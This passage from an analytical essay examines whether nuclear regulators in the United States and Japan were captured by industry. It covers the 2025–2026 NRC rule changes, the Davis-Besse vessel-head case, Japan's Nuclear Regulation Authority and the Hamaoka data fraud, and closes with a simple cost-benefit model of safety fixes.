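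At the signing, the White House said the orders would not remove any of the five commissioners. Three weeks later the president fired one of them, Christopher Hanson, in a brief email that gave no reason. He was the first commissioner any president had fired, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. A White House spokeswoman told NPR that organisations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction" (*President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 2025). Hanson said the dismissal was without cause.

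### The rules of 2026

By September 2026 the rewrite covered 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents, according to a letter to the NRC's chairman that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published. Part 53, a licensing framework for reactors of any type, became final in March 2026, but Congress had asked for it before the order, in a 2019 law.

An NRC rule of 22 October lets companies reuse test data and analyses from reactors they demonstrated for the Department of Energy or the Department of Defense. The order had told the NRC not to revisit risks that those departments had already addressed. The NRC says that nothing in the rule "allows the NRC to forego an independent review" (FedScoop, *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*). Applicants must also show how the commercial plant differs from the demonstration, including its site and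 hazards. Reusing good data is sensible, but reviewers under a deadline may accept another body's conclusions unchecked, as NISA did with the engineering society's tsunami method.

A second rule, published on 3 November, limits contested hearings, which often took years, to 18 months for the most complex cases, 12 for simpler ones and six for the simplest. Hearings can now begin before NRC staff finish their technical review, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026). This could let objectors raise a problem while there is still time to fix it, but they may have to argue without seeing the staff's conclusions. The NRC dropped two proposals that would have made objecting harder, including one to limit representation by non-lawyers, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).

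A rule published on 17 November would also weaken the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the outside experts whose 1976 request about Unit 2 the NRC's staff had put aside. The NRC would no longer have to send the committee applications to renew old licences, and the committee could no longer expect a response within 90 days when it recommends a new regulation. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the committee's reviews would leave out emergency preparedness beyond the plant, which regulators had neglected before both accidents. The committee's chairman spoke well of the rule, although the Kemeny Commission had wanted to make the committee harder to ignore. The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections.

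In July 2026 the NRC proposed to drop the requirement that radiation doses be "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). The requirement rests on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose and that no dose is completely safe. At the commonly used figure of about 5 per cent per sievert, an extra millisievert adds a risk of about 1 in 20,000. Critics say that if no dose is harmless, a plant has no natural point at which to stop spending on protection. The word "reasonably" is meant to set a limit by allowing cost to be taken into account.

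The order says the model lacks a sound scientific basis. Guerra and Khlaaf reply that the main international radiation bodies have repeatedly reviewed the evidence and kept the model. They acknowledge that risk estimates at low doses are uncertain, with some studies finding much higher risks and others finding none. That uncertainty could justify revisiting the limits, but it doesn't support the order's claim. ALARA mostly governs routine exposure, so dropping it would affect meltdown risk less than weakening inspections would.

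The NRC was also considering cutting annual inspection hours by 40 per cent, according to an internal document that CNN saw (Nilsen, 2026, *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has*). The inspectors stationed at each plant would stay.

### The objection that the NRC has lost its independence

Guerra and Khlaaf, writing for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies, argue that the White House is using a supposed AI arms race to justify discarding safety standards, because data centres need power sooner than anyone can build reactors under the existing rules. They object that the order requires the NRC to consult the Departments of Defense and Energy on radiation limits, since both want AI adopted quickly and may lack the expertise. In a separate appeal, *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Independence*, the institute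 asks federal policymakers to reverse the changes.

The administration openly linked the order to AI. The order lists artificial intelligence among the industries that nuclear power could supply, and an official at the signing mentioned AI data centres. A companion order made it possible to build reactors on federal land without the NRC having a direct role in approving them. But the administration gave other reasons, including energy security and exports, and Congress had ordered faster licensing before Trump returned to office. Guerra and Khlaaf also overstate what the NRC has lost when they say it had been shielded from political and industry influence since 1974, because the Kemeny Commission did not find that it was.

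Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, compared the danger of political influence to Fukushima, telling CNN that if it stops a regulator from regulating properly, "the entire country is at risk". Bradley Crowell, a serving commissioner, told Congress in May 2026 that the agency was losing its most experienced people and replacing them with "interns and fellows". The administration's 2027 budget would cut nearly 200 more posts. Crowell's complaint is more worrying, because an agency with fixed deadlines and fewer experts will find it harder to check what applicants tell it, even without political pressure from the White House.

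The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, a former inspector, answered the charge at an energy conference. He said that "independence does not mean isolation" and argued that rising demand for power requires faster licensing (Acharya, 2026, *Independence does not mean isolation*). He points to the NRC's results in the first year of Executive Order 14300. The agency approved the first commercial advanced reactor in decades, in Wyoming, and extended the Robinson plant's licence in under 12 months, its fastest review of that kind, according to POWER's *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026). The head of the industry's trade association credits many of the changes to the ADVANCE Act and says the NRC must keep its rigorous standards.

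These results show that the NRC can work faster, but not whether it missed anything, because most of the new rules are only months old and the new reactors have not run yet.

### Whether presidential pressure counts as capture

Pressure from a president is not capture by itself, because Carpenter and Moss's test requires deliberate action by the industry. A president who wants more reactors for his own reasons is making policy, even if the policy is bad. But the test doesn't require companies to lobby the regulator directly, so persuading a president to pressure the regulator could count as capture. Stigler expected industries to work through politicians.

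It is also harder here than in Japan to say what the public interest requires. If the over-regulation argument is right, looser rules may serve the public as well as the industry. The case for capture therefore has to rest on particular changes that are hard to defend as corrections of over-regulation. Fewer inspections of ageing reactors would be better evidence than faster approval of a familiar design.

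So far the evidence of industry action is thin. Executives stood beside the president when he signed the orders. One of them, Joe Dominguez, who runs Constellation, the country's largest nuclear operator, complained that his industry was "answering silly questions". NPR reported that another led a company whose reactor design the NRC had rejected for lack of information about possible accidents. Two reactor developers, Valar Atomics and Deep Fission, supported the October data rule. According to an opinion piece in Fierce Network, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta spend tens of millions of dollars a year on lobbying, but that covers many subjects besides reactors. This shows that companies welcomed the changes, but one would expect that even if the idea had not come from them.

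The American Nuclear Society (2025), a professional body, objected to Hanson's dismissal, warning that arbitrary removals create uncertainty and could delay new reactors. The society does not speak for nuclear companies, but its objection is some evidence that not everyone in the industry wanted the dismissal.

The NRC does not regulate the technology companies, so pressure from them would, strictly speaking, be pressure from the nuclear industry's customers. But Guerra and Khlaaf report that AI developers are also investing directly in nuclear suppliers, and an investor in a reactor company has much the same interest in an easy licence as the company itself.

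To establish capture, an investigator would need evidence of several kinds:

- drafts of the orders, and correspondence between companies and the White House or the DOGE team, to show who proposed each change;
- the NRC staff's technical advice before and after the orders, including formal objections, which the Senate letter asks the agency to hand over;
- a comparison of each company's requests with the final rules, to see whether the NRC granted them against that advice;
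- signs that the president would not have made the same changes without the companies' requests.

It is probably hardest to establish whether the president would have acted anyway, because he has publicly set a goal of quadrupling nuclear capacity by 2050. This was also the hardest point to establish for Japan's regulators.

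## Whether separating regulators from promotion reduced industry influence

The US Congress in 1974 and Japan's Diet in 2012 tried to correct lenient nuclear regulation by taking it away from the bodies that promoted nuclear power. If the promotional mandate had caused the leniency, regulators should have become stricter afterwards, especially where strictness would cost a utility a lot of money. Separation should have changed much less if the cause was lobbying or reliance on the utilities' information.

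The effect of each reform is hard to isolate because it applied to every reactor in its country at once, leaving none under the old arrangement for comparison, and came with other changes. Better evidence comes from a handful of decisions in which officials had to choose between imposing costs on a utility and accepting a possible hazard.

### The NRC's first decades

The 1974 act abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, moved its research and promotion to a new energy agency that later became part of the Department of Energy, and gave the NRC only its regulatory work. But the NRC opened in January 1975 with the old commission's regulatory staff and rules, which may help explain why the Kemeny Commission still found a promotional outlook there in 1979. Five years of separation had not removed that outlook, though this doesn't prove that separation could never work.

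GAO supported President Carter's 1980 reorganisation of the NRC, which put the chairman in charge of running the agency and left policy to the five commissioners. But it complained that the NRC had made little progress in deciding what level of safety was enough. Until that level is set, an official who wants to refuse a utility's request can't point to a limit that it would exceed. One recommendation after Three Mile Island was to give citizens' groups money and legal help in licensing cases, as Nader had wanted, but Congress later barred the NRC from paying them.

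The NRC had begun stationing permanent inspectors at some plants before the Three Mile Island accident, and it extended this to all plants afterwards. The industry also created its own inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in 1979. INPO sends teams of experienced operators and engineers to examine and grade each plant. It keeps the grades from the public, but the heads of the utilities learn how their plants compare.

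Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk in the Financial Services*, explain why companies would pay for this. After Three Mile Island, they realised that another accident anywhere could close every reactor in the country, because other fuels could replace nuclear power. The head of Detroit Edison told his colleagues that each company was "a hostage of every other licensee". The companies therefore had a selfish reason to want stricter supervision of their own industry, which Stigler's theory hardly allows for. Taylor and Wolak contrast them with the large banks, which could expect the economy to still need them after a crisis.

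They credit INPO with much of the improvement in American plants. Their main measure is the capacity factor, a plant's output divided by what it would produce if it ran at full power all year. Reactors are cheap to run once built, so owners run them whenever they can, and a higher capacity factor means fewer breakdowns and shorter outages. The national figure rose from under 50 per cent in the early 1970s to almost 91 per cent in 2010, and the United States had no major accident after Three Mile Island.

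These figures can't show which reform worked. The rise began before the NRC existed and continued through the arrival of resident inspectors, INPO and better simulators, and then through the deregulation of electricity prices, which let owners profit from each extra hour of running. The capacity factor is also at best an indirect measure of safety, because an owner can raise it for a while by postponing a shutdown needed to check for cracks.

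The Project on Government Oversight, a campaign group, reached the opposite conclusion in the mid-1990s. Its report *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* takes its title from an NRC official's complaint that the agency had given in to industry pressure. The group counted 62 high-priority generic issues since 1984 and found that the NRC had closed 33 of them without requiring anything. Another 76 high-priority improvements the NRC had decided on were still missing at various plants.

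The 33 closed issues are weaker evidence than they look, because the NRC studies a problem to learn whether it needs a remedy, and some studies should find that it doesn't. The missing improvements are harder to excuse, because the NRC had already concluded that a change was worthwhile. POGO also quotes Ivan Selin, a former NRC chairman, on valves that the agency suspected were faulty. The industry denied the problem without investigating it, and the NRC had to spend its own time and money proving that it existed. An agency that must prove a fault in someone else's equipment before it can act will often act late, even if nobody in the agency wants to please the industry.

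### The shutdown order at Davis-Besse

By 2001, the NRC had been separate from the agencies promoting nuclear power for more than 26 years. That autumn, it had to decide whether to shut down Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. In 1977, the plant's operators had made the same mistake that operators at Three Mile Island made in 1979.

The lid of the Davis-Besse reactor, called the vessel head, was about six inches of carbon steel with a thin stainless steel lining. Sixty-nine metal tubes, called nozzles, passed through it to guide the control rods. The cooling water contained boric acid, which can corrode carbon steel. Early in 2001, the owner of the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around some of that plant's nozzles. If a crack went all the way around, the pressure could force the nozzle out, and cooling water would escape through the hole.

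*NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head*, by the NRC's Inspector General, Hubert Bell (2002), describes what followed. On 3 August 2001 the NRC asked the owners of the twelve reactors most at risk to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could wait. By mid-November, the owners of eleven had inspected, agreed to inspect in time, or obtained a short extension. FirstEnergy, which ran the twelfth, Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until it shut the plant down for refuelling on 30 March 2002. Inspections had found cracks in all six other reactors from the same manufacturer.

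The NRC's staff drafted an order requiring FirstEnergy's plant to close by the end of the year. The director of reactor regulation wrote that running it any longer without an inspection would be "unacceptable", and the agency's lawyers had no objection. The draft went to the five commissioners on 21 November. About six days later, a senior NRC manager told FirstEnergy's president about the order and asked what the company could offer to avoid it, and the company gave the NRC a list that afternoon.

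FirstEnergy offered to shut down on 16 February, run the reactor slightly cooler until then, and assign an operator to respond if a nozzle failed. Between 12 and 16 NRC staff met on 28 November to consider the offer. They first voted on whether to accept it or issue the order, and three wanted the order. They then voted on the narrower question of whether a nozzle was likely to fail before 16 February, and everyone agreed that it wasn't. The director accepted the offer the next day, although his staff told the commissioners' assistants that the plan did not explicitly meet four of the agency's five safety principles.

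The NRC's analysts had also estimated the chance of a nozzle failing and draining the reactor at about 2 × 10⁻² per year, and the chance that such a failure would damage the core at 2.7 × 10⁻³. Multiplying the two gives a core damage risk of 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ per year, or about 1 in 18,500, and roughly 1 in 140,000 for the 47 days of extra running. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) notes that the yearly figure exceeded what the NRC generally accepted. GAO's three consultants thought the estimate too uncertain to be of much use. One of them was Thomas Pigford, who had defended the NRC's licensing rules against the rest of the Kemeny Commission.

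The calculation also left out the danger that Davis-Besse faced. On 7 March 2002, while repairing cracked nozzles, FirstEnergy found a hole the size of a pineapple in the vessel head. Acid leaking from a nozzle had dissolved the full six inches of steel. Only the lining, about a third of an inch thick, still held back the water, and it had begun to bulge. The NRC later estimated that the head might have lasted another 2 to 13 months.

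### The owner's finances

The Inspector General concluded that the delay was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on the company. FirstEnergy's president had told the director that an early shutdown would be costly. The director said the NRC "should take that business case into consideration" if safety was maintained. By then, reducing unnecessary burdens on the industry was one of the agency's official goals.

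Richard Meserve, the NRC's chairman, rejected the charge on behalf of all the commissioners. Meserve (2003), in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel*, pointed out that the August request had let owners justify a later date. He said that the staff had unanimously seen no significant safety concern and that the cracks turned out to be within the range they had predicted. He thought it unfair to condemn the decision because of corrosion that nobody at the NRC knew about at the time.

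He was right about the cracks. But the unanimous answer addressed only the second, narrower question, and he didn't mention the three people who had first wanted to issue the order. The NRC kept no record of who attended the meeting or how they voted, and it took a year to write down its reasons. Meserve conceded that it should have written them down earlier. GAO found nothing in the files to support or refute the Inspector General's finding about a financial motive, so that finding rests mostly on interviews.

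Some of the reasons for waiting were practical. One engineer believed the whole country had only two sets of the inspection equipment, so the plant might have sat idle until one was free. But no one suggested that waiting made a nozzle failure less likely, and FirstEnergy benefited most. The order might not have been necessary, because the company's president had told the director that he would close the plant before the new year if the NRC's experts remained unconvinced, and that a telephone call would be enough. When the NRC called, it asked him for a reason not to shut down.

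This resembles the 1993 episode in which Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission asked utilities to justify their own exemption. The NRC's engineers did argue about FirstEnergy's offer, whereas the Diet commission found no such argument in the Japanese case. But the engineers also seem to have required too much proof. The law allowed the NRC to act whenever it lacked reasonable assurance of safety, yet several staff members told the Inspector General that they needed certain proof of a leak, which they could get only by shutting the plant. Meserve denied that the agency applied such a standard, but by GAO's count it had ordered only one operating plant to close in 28 years, after finding control-room staff asleep.

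A single decision would not meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. FirstEnergy lobbied openly for its own plant and got half of what it asked for. But the case is evidence against the idea that a promotional mandate caused leniency, because the NRC had no such mandate in 2001 and still treated a utility's costs as its concern.

### What the inspectors saw

Two NRC inspectors worked at Davis-Besse every day while the reactor head corroded, and there were plenty of signs. FirstEnergy cleaned boric acid out of the building's air coolers 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001, and filters in the radiation monitors clogged hundreds of times, some of them with rust. A company official said that in 2000 he showed one inspector photographs of rust-coloured deposits on the head. The inspector didn't remember the photographs, but told investigators that he wouldn't have thought them important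 and would have expected the company to clean up the deposits.

GAO attributes most of this to inspectors not knowing what the deposits meant and to long-standing vacancies in the regional office. The NRC also considered FirstEnergy a good performer, so it looked less closely. It had dropped its inspection procedure for acid corrosion in 2000 because inspectors rarely had time to use it. *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry* (Bell, 2004) records that the agency's own staff later conceded an "institutional failure". Stationing inspectors at plants had been one of the main reforms after Three Mile Island, and here it gave the NRC the information but no one who could interpret it.

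FirstEnergy had put off for more than a decade a modification that would have made the head easier to inspect, mainly because of the cost. In 2006 the company agreed to pay $28 million and admitted that employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC while arguing to delay the inspection. NRC staff would probably have voted differently if they had known the truth about earlier inspections, so what looks like deference to the company may partly have resulted from false information.

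Other countries took cracked nozzles more seriously than the United States did. France required frequent inspections, and owners there replaced many vessel heads. Japan replaced the heads it thought most likely to crack, even though no one had found cracks in them. GAO doesn't say how much of this the regulators ordered and how much the utilities chose, and in France the cost of repeated inspections made a new head attractive. Even so, on this one hazard France and Japan were more careful than the United States, which had separated regulation from promotion more fully than they had.

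### The Nuclear Regulation Authority

Japan's 2012 reform gave its nuclear regulator more legal independence and stronger powers. The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) has five commissioners, whom the prime minister appoints with the Diet's consent and cannot dismiss merely for an unwelcome decision. The law bars current employees of nuclear companies from serving as commissioners. The NRA belongs administratively to the environment ministry but decides cases independently. It holds its main meetings in public, and the law now lets it order an existing plant to meet new rules or stop running.

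The Diet commission had asked for a regulator that was independent, transparent, professional, unified and proactive. The NRA came close on some of these:

- *Independence.* The law bars staff from returning to the ministries that promote nuclear power, but for the first five years it allowed exceptions where a transfer was unavoidable. The Diet commission had wanted none. Most of the NRA's first employees also came from NISA and the other bodies it replaced.
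- *Transparency.* This was probably the largest improvement, since NISA had given its tsunami instructions in private and kept no notes.
- *Professional skill.* The NRA absorbed a technical support organisation in 2014, but a team from the International Atomic Energy Agency that visited in 2016 still wanted it to strengthen its expertise. The same team praised its independence and openness.
- *Unity.* One body now does the work that NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission used to share. But local governments still write the evacuation plans, and the NRA can approve a reactor without judging whether the people nearby could get away.
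- *Proactive rule-making.* The NRA has the power to apply new knowledge to old plants. The Diet never created the further independent commissions that were supposed to keep asking whether it did so.

The 2016 visitors also asked for more flexible inspections. In 2020 the NRA replaced NISA's fixed checks with a system that lets inspectors enter plants freely and choose what to look at.

### Sendai and Tsuruga

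The NRA's decisions differ from NISA's most clearly when a company was late. NISA had let TEPCO's seismic re-check slip for years without consequence. After 2011 the NRA set a deadline for each plant to build a backup control facility that could survive a terrorist attack. In 2019 several utilities said they would miss it and asked for more time. The NRA refused, and Kyushu Electric had to stop both reactors at its Sendai plant in 2020. According to Asia Pacific Initiative, they were among nine reactors that had restarted by then, and six more had been approved and were waiting to restart.

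In November 2024 the NRA refused permission to restart Unit 2 at the Tsuruga plant on the Sea of Japan. It was the first reactor to fail a review under the post-Fukushima rules. The rules forbid important buildings above a fault that may move, and the NRA decided that the owner, Japan Atomic Power, had not ruled out an active fault under the reactor. The company had applied nine years earlier, and the review had paused after NRA staff learned that the company had rewritten geological descriptions in its documents.

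The applicant for Tsuruga 2 had to show that the site was safe, and it lost because the evidence stayed uncertain. At Davis-Besse, the NRC's staff had required evidence that the plant was unsafe. The cases differ somewhat, because Tsuruga 2 was already idle and a refusal did not cut off a running plant's income. But its owner, a company jointly owned by the big utilities, still faced the loss of a very valuable reactor. NISA seems very unlikely to have made the same decision.

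However, fourteen Japanese reactors had restarted by the end of 2024. A regulator that refuses one reactor and approves many could be strict, or could have refused the easiest case to look strict. The approvals alone are not enough to tell which, because the utilities spent heavily on sea walls and backup power to get them and gave up on many older reactors without applying.

### Hamaoka's earthquake data

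Hamaoka stands on the Pacific coast above the boundary between two tectonic plates, so the strength of the earthquake its designers assume matters more there than at almost any other Japanese plant. Its owner, Chubu Electric, applied to restart two reactors in 2014 and 2015. In September 2023 the NRA approved the company's figure of 1,200 gal for the assumed earthquake, according to an AFP report published on SpaceWar.

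Chubu told the NRA that it had taken 20 seismic waves at random and chosen one close to their average. Nuclear Engineering International reports that Chubu had instead asked a contractor to pick favourable data from more than 1,000 candidates, and in some cases from nearly 30,000.

Suppose, as a simplified version of the trick, that the contractor sorts 1,000 waves into 50 batches of 20, keeps the batch with the lowest average, and then follows the declared method honestly. The standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) is smaller for averages of 20 random waves than for single waves, by a factor of √20, or about 4.5. The lowest of 50 such averages will typically lie about 2.25 of these smaller deviations below the true average, which is half a standard deviation of the original waves. With 30,000 waves, the gap would grow to about three quarters of a standard deviation. A reviewer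 who saw only the chosen 20 would have nothing to object to, because every wave would be genuine.

The NRA's reviewers did not catch Chubu Electric's data cherry-picking. An informant reported it in February 2025 through the reporting system under the reactor law, and the NRA questioned Chubu repeatedly from May until the company confirmed the misconduct in December (*Chubu Electric's Data Cherry-Picking Discovered via Whistleblowing*). Chubu announced it on 5 January 2026. The NRA's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, called it "a fabrication of screening data" (Adnkronos, *Japan NRA Blasts Chubu Electric over N-Plant Data Fraud*). He suspended the review and said the NRA would have to start again (Adnkronos, *Chubu Electric N-Plant Screening to Be Scrapped*). On 26 January, inspectors entered the company's headquarters to examine records and interview staff (The Star, *Japan's nuclear watchdog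 starts probe of plant operator's HQ over data fraud*, 2026).

By July the NRA also suspected a cover-up. Yamanaka said he felt there had been "malicious intent", according to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Suspected of N-Plant Data Fraud Cover-Up* (2026). Jiji Press notes that assuming a weaker earthquake could have saved Chubu money on reinforcement and shortened the work, which is a possible but unproven motive.

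The NRA handled the informant far better than its predecessors had handled theirs. In 2000 an engineer reported that TEPCO had faked inspection records, and officials gave his name to TEPCO and took two years to make the matter public. The NRA normally publishes its dealings with utilities, but it kept its own informant's case quiet for most of a year, partly to protect the informant, and that exception seems justified.

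In one respect, the fraud suggests that the utilities had lost influence. Before 2011 they could help write the seismic guideline and the tsunami method, and NISA accepted the results. Chubu apparently thought it needed to deceive the NRA. This is not very reassuring, because the deception worked for years and might have continued if one person had kept quiet.

### How long a reactor may run

In 2012 the Diet limited reactors to forty years of operation, with one extension of up to twenty years if the NRA agreed. By mid-2024 the NRA had granted extensions to eight reactors. In 2023 the government moved the limit into a law that METI administers. Owners may now exclude from the limit any time a reactor spent shut down for reviews or court orders, so a reactor can still be running more than sixty years after it first started.

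The NRA had said that the length of a reactor's life was a policy question and that its own job was to check the condition of the plant. It kept that job, and must now approve a plan for managing ageing at thirty years and every ten years after that. This division is defensible, because steel does not change abruptly at forty years. But one of the five commissioners, the geologist Akira Ishiwatari, voted against the change because he saw no safety reason for it. NRA officials had also met METI's staff to discuss the matter before the commissioners took it up in public, which is the kind of contact that the Diet commission had wanted to bring into the open.

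Separation has probably made Japan's regulator more willing to refuse a utility or stop a reactor, and the public meetings make quiet concessions harder. The evidence for a similar change in the United States is weaker, and at Davis-Besse the NRC sought a compromise when it had grounds for an order. Regulators in both countries still relied on companies' own accounts of their plants after separation. Separation also did not prevent later governments from bringing promotion back. Japan's government did so when it returned the limit on reactor lifetimes to METI, and the American executive orders of 2025 did so more directly.

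## Which features of an approval regime let it fail

Regulators still relied on what companies told them after regulation was separated from promotion, so a duty to promote the industry can explain only part of their leniency. Both countries' approval regimes had other weaknesses that could do harm even in an agency with no interest in promoting the industry. The table compares seven features. The American entries cover the years up to 1979 and are based mostly on the Kemeny Commission's findings, while the Japanese entries run up to 2011 and are based mostly on NAIIC's.

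| Feature | How it weakens a review | United States | Japan | Does it need capture to do harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotional duty | Refusing a plant counts as a failure of the agency's own programme | Congress removed it in 1974, but the outlook survived | Strong: NISA belonged to METI | No |
| Dependence on the applicant's data and standards | The regulator misses whatever the company leaves out | Strong: utilities classified their own equipment and reported their own mishaps | Strong: utilities helped write the tsunami method and re-checked their own plants | No, though a company can exploit it |
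| Review after the money is spent | Changes cost more, so fewer seem worthwhile | Strong: the full review came when the plant was nearly finished | Weak at the first permit, strong in later checks | No |
| Categories that let officials defer a problem | The plant gets its approval and nobody has to finish the work | Strong: "generic issues" without firm deadlines | Strong, in another form: "voluntary" severe-accident measures | No, but somebody has to neglect the deferred work |
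| Reluctance to reopen past approvals | New knowledge doesn't reach old plants | Partial: some exemptions, some upgrades | Strong: no clear backfitting power, and fear of lawsuits | No |
| Secrecy | Outsiders can't challenge a weak decision | Partial: private negotiations before public hearings | Strong: NISA kept no record of its tsunami instructions | No, but it mainly protects failures that have another cause |
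| Weak sanctions | Delay costs the company less than compliance | Partial: slow and reduced fines | Strong: no compulsory orders and no penalty for lateness | No |

An agency could have all seven features and approve a dangerous plant without any lobbying by the industry. In GAO's account of Three Mile Island, the NRC knew of many deficiencies and thought most of them unimportant, which could have caused harm without lobbying. These features therefore help explain why a regime might fail, but finding them is not in itself evidence that the industry captured it.

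The industry may still have created a feature or fought to keep it, as FEPC did with the voluntary measures. POGO, a campaign group, quotes an NRC spokesperson who said in 1984 that the agency had developed generic issues "deliberately as an accommodation to the nuclear power industry". The admission is damaging if POGO quoted it fairly, but it doesn't show who wanted the accommodation. The NRC was keen to issue licences and could have invented the category of generic issues without any utility asking for it.

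### How the features reinforce one another

A late review makes refusal expensive, and a deferral category lets officials avoid refusing by licensing the plant while the agency keeps studying the problem. Once the plant is earning money, fixing the problem may mean shutting the plant down, so officials who dislike reopening approvals have another reason to leave the study unfinished.

The NRC's backlog of such studies persisted after the reforms that followed Three Mile Island. According to GAO, the agency had 163 unresolved generic issues in December 1986 and considered 32 of them a significant risk to public health and safety. Over the previous two fiscal years it had identified 41 issues and resolved 32, so the backlog was growing. At that pace the NRC would have needed about ten years to clear it, even with no new issues.

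Dependence on the company's analysis is hardest to notice when the analysis covers only part of the plant, as TEPCO's interim seismic report on Unit 5 at Fukushima Daiichi did. NAIIC reports that TEPCO and NISA both confirmed after the accident that some important pipes and supports in Unit 5 had not met the seismic standard when the earthquake struck. A visual inspection found no significant damage to them. But NISA had accepted a reassuring report on a unit with substandard parts, and a fuller check could have found those parts before the earthquake.

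The NRC sometimes deferred to the industry over its own staff. By POGO's account, NRC managers once accepted all 25,000 of the industry's "opinions" on new technical specifications, the operating limits attached to a plant's licence, although the staff objected. Many of the opinions were probably trivial, but managers weighing them individually would surely have rejected a few.

Weak sanctions make it cheaper for a company to delay safety repairs. *Nation's Nuclear Power Plants Average a Fine a Week in Safety Penalties* (Los Angeles Times, 1991) describes an Associated Press review of enforcement records, which found that American plants had paid $18.5 million in fines since 1987, at more than one fine a week. The average fine was therefore less than $75,000. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells its power at 3 cents per kilowatt-hour takes in $30,000 an hour, so it would earn back the average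 fine in about two and a half hours and the largest single fine, $1.25 million, in less than two days. An owner who avoided a week's shutdown by postponing a repair would make money even after paying the largest fine. Fines also bring bad publicity, which may hurt a company more than the fine itself, but the number of violations that led to fines stayed fairly constant from year to year.

People living near a reactor have the strongest interest in strict regulation, but secrecy keeps them from learning that they have anything to complain about. Of the Fukushima evacuees who answered NAIIC's survey, fewer than 15 per cent said they had received evacuation training for a nuclear disaster, and fewer than 10 per cent said anyone had told them an accident was possible. One resident of Futaba had asked at a TEPCO lecture whether the plants were absolutely safe. The rest of the audience, many of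 them relatives of TEPCO employees, looked at the resident like someone who had not understood the lecture.

### Failures before and after approval

The two regimes failed at different stages. The NRC had licensed Unit 2 at Three Mile Island only thirteen months before the accident, and could have found much of the trouble by then. The relief valve at Davis-Besse had stuck open five months before Unit 2 got its licence. The features that mattered most were therefore those that weaken the original review: the utility's say over which equipment counted as safety-related, the late timing, and the deferred issues. Reluctance to reopen old approvals mattered less, although Unit 2's early construction permit exempted it from some newer standards.

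Even a strict regulator would have had little reason to refuse the original permits for Fukushima Daiichi, and the worst failures came decades later. The government issued its warning about the Japan Trench in 2002, 36 years after the permit for Unit 1, and TEPCO calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could rise higher than the site. The features that mattered by then were the reluctance to reopen approvals, the secrecy about tsunamis and the lack of a penalty for delay.

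NAIIC found that Japan's nuclear laws assumed no natural disaster would be worse than past ones, and that the government amended them only piecemeal, usually after an accident. This works badly for a plant that may run for forty years or more, because geologists will keep learning about its site after it opens.

No single reform would have dealt with both accidents. The combined hearing that the Kemeny Commission proposed might have improved the review of Three Mile Island Unit 2, but it would have done nothing about Fukushima's tsunami estimate, which went out of date in 2002. A clear power to order backfits would have been valuable in Japan. The NRC already had that power in 1979, but it did not help at Three Mile Island because the agency had not decided that anything there needed changing.

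### What a fix is worth

In a calculation with assumed numbers, late review can do more harm than a biased regulator, although it seems the least harmful of the seven features.

Suppose a safety fix would reduce the yearly chance of a major accident by 1 in 10,000 for 30 years, and that the accident would cost the public $50 billion. Without discounting, the fix is worth

30 × (1/10,000) × $50 billion = $150 million.

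An impartial regulator requires the fix whenever it costs less than $150 million. Another regulator counts the company's costs in full but gives harm to the public half weight, so it requires the fix only when it costs less than $75 million.

Suppose an impartial regulator requires a safety fix that costs up to $150 million, and a biased one requires it only up to $75 million. If the designers can make the change on paper for $5 million, both require it. If it means tearing out concrete and pipework in a finished plant for $350 million, both waive it, and the impartial regulator is right to do so. They disagree only when the cost falls between their limits. At $100 million, for example, the impartial regulator requires the fix and the biased one waives it. The plant is equally dangerous without the fix whatever the reason for the waiver, so nobody could tell from an accident whether bias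 had caused it to be waived.

In the same calculation, the biased regulator loses society $50 million by waiving a $100 million fix that was worth $150 million. Its worst mistake is to waive a fix priced just above $75 million, which loses nearly $75 million. If an impartial regulator reviews the plant so late that a $5 million change has become a $350 million one, society loses $145 million, about twice as much as it can lose through the biased regulator's worst mistake.

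Real cases are harder to judge because the value of a fix is itself disputable. If the regulator discounts future benefits at 3 per cent a year, the fix is worth only about $98 million, and even the impartial regulator narrowly declines it at $100 million. The risk estimate causes more trouble. Let *C* be the cost of the fix, *p* the yearly reduction in risk, *n* the number of years, *L* the loss from an accident and *w* the weight the regulator gives to public harm. It requires the fix when

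*C* < *w* × *p* × *n* × *L*.

An official who halves *w*, the weight given to the public, makes the same decisions as one who honestly believes the risk *p* is half as large, because *w* and *p* appear only as a product. To tell them apart, investigators need the agency's records of what its officials thought the risk was. The NRC's estimate for Davis-Besse in 2001 was so uncertain that it could have supported almost any reasonable decision.

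Some of the failures before the two accidents were failures to take precautions that even a heavily biased regulator should have favored. The NRC could have relayed the 1977 warning from Davis-Besse with little effort, and mobile generators for Fukushima Daiichi would have cost little compared with the damage they might have prevented.

TEPCO also worried that buying the equipment would help residents sue to close its reactors. Suppose that an order to buy $5 million worth of generators gave residents an extra 5 per cent chance of persuading a court to close a reactor worth $3 billion to its owner. The order would then cost the company $155 million on average, nearly all of it from the lawsuit. A regulator that included this legal risk in the cost would refuse a fix worth $150 million, even if it gave public harm full weight. It should not include the risk this way, because the public also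 benefits when a court closes an unsafe reactor. Reluctance to reopen approvals can therefore make cheap precautions look too expensive to officials who think they are being fair.

### What the statistical studies can show

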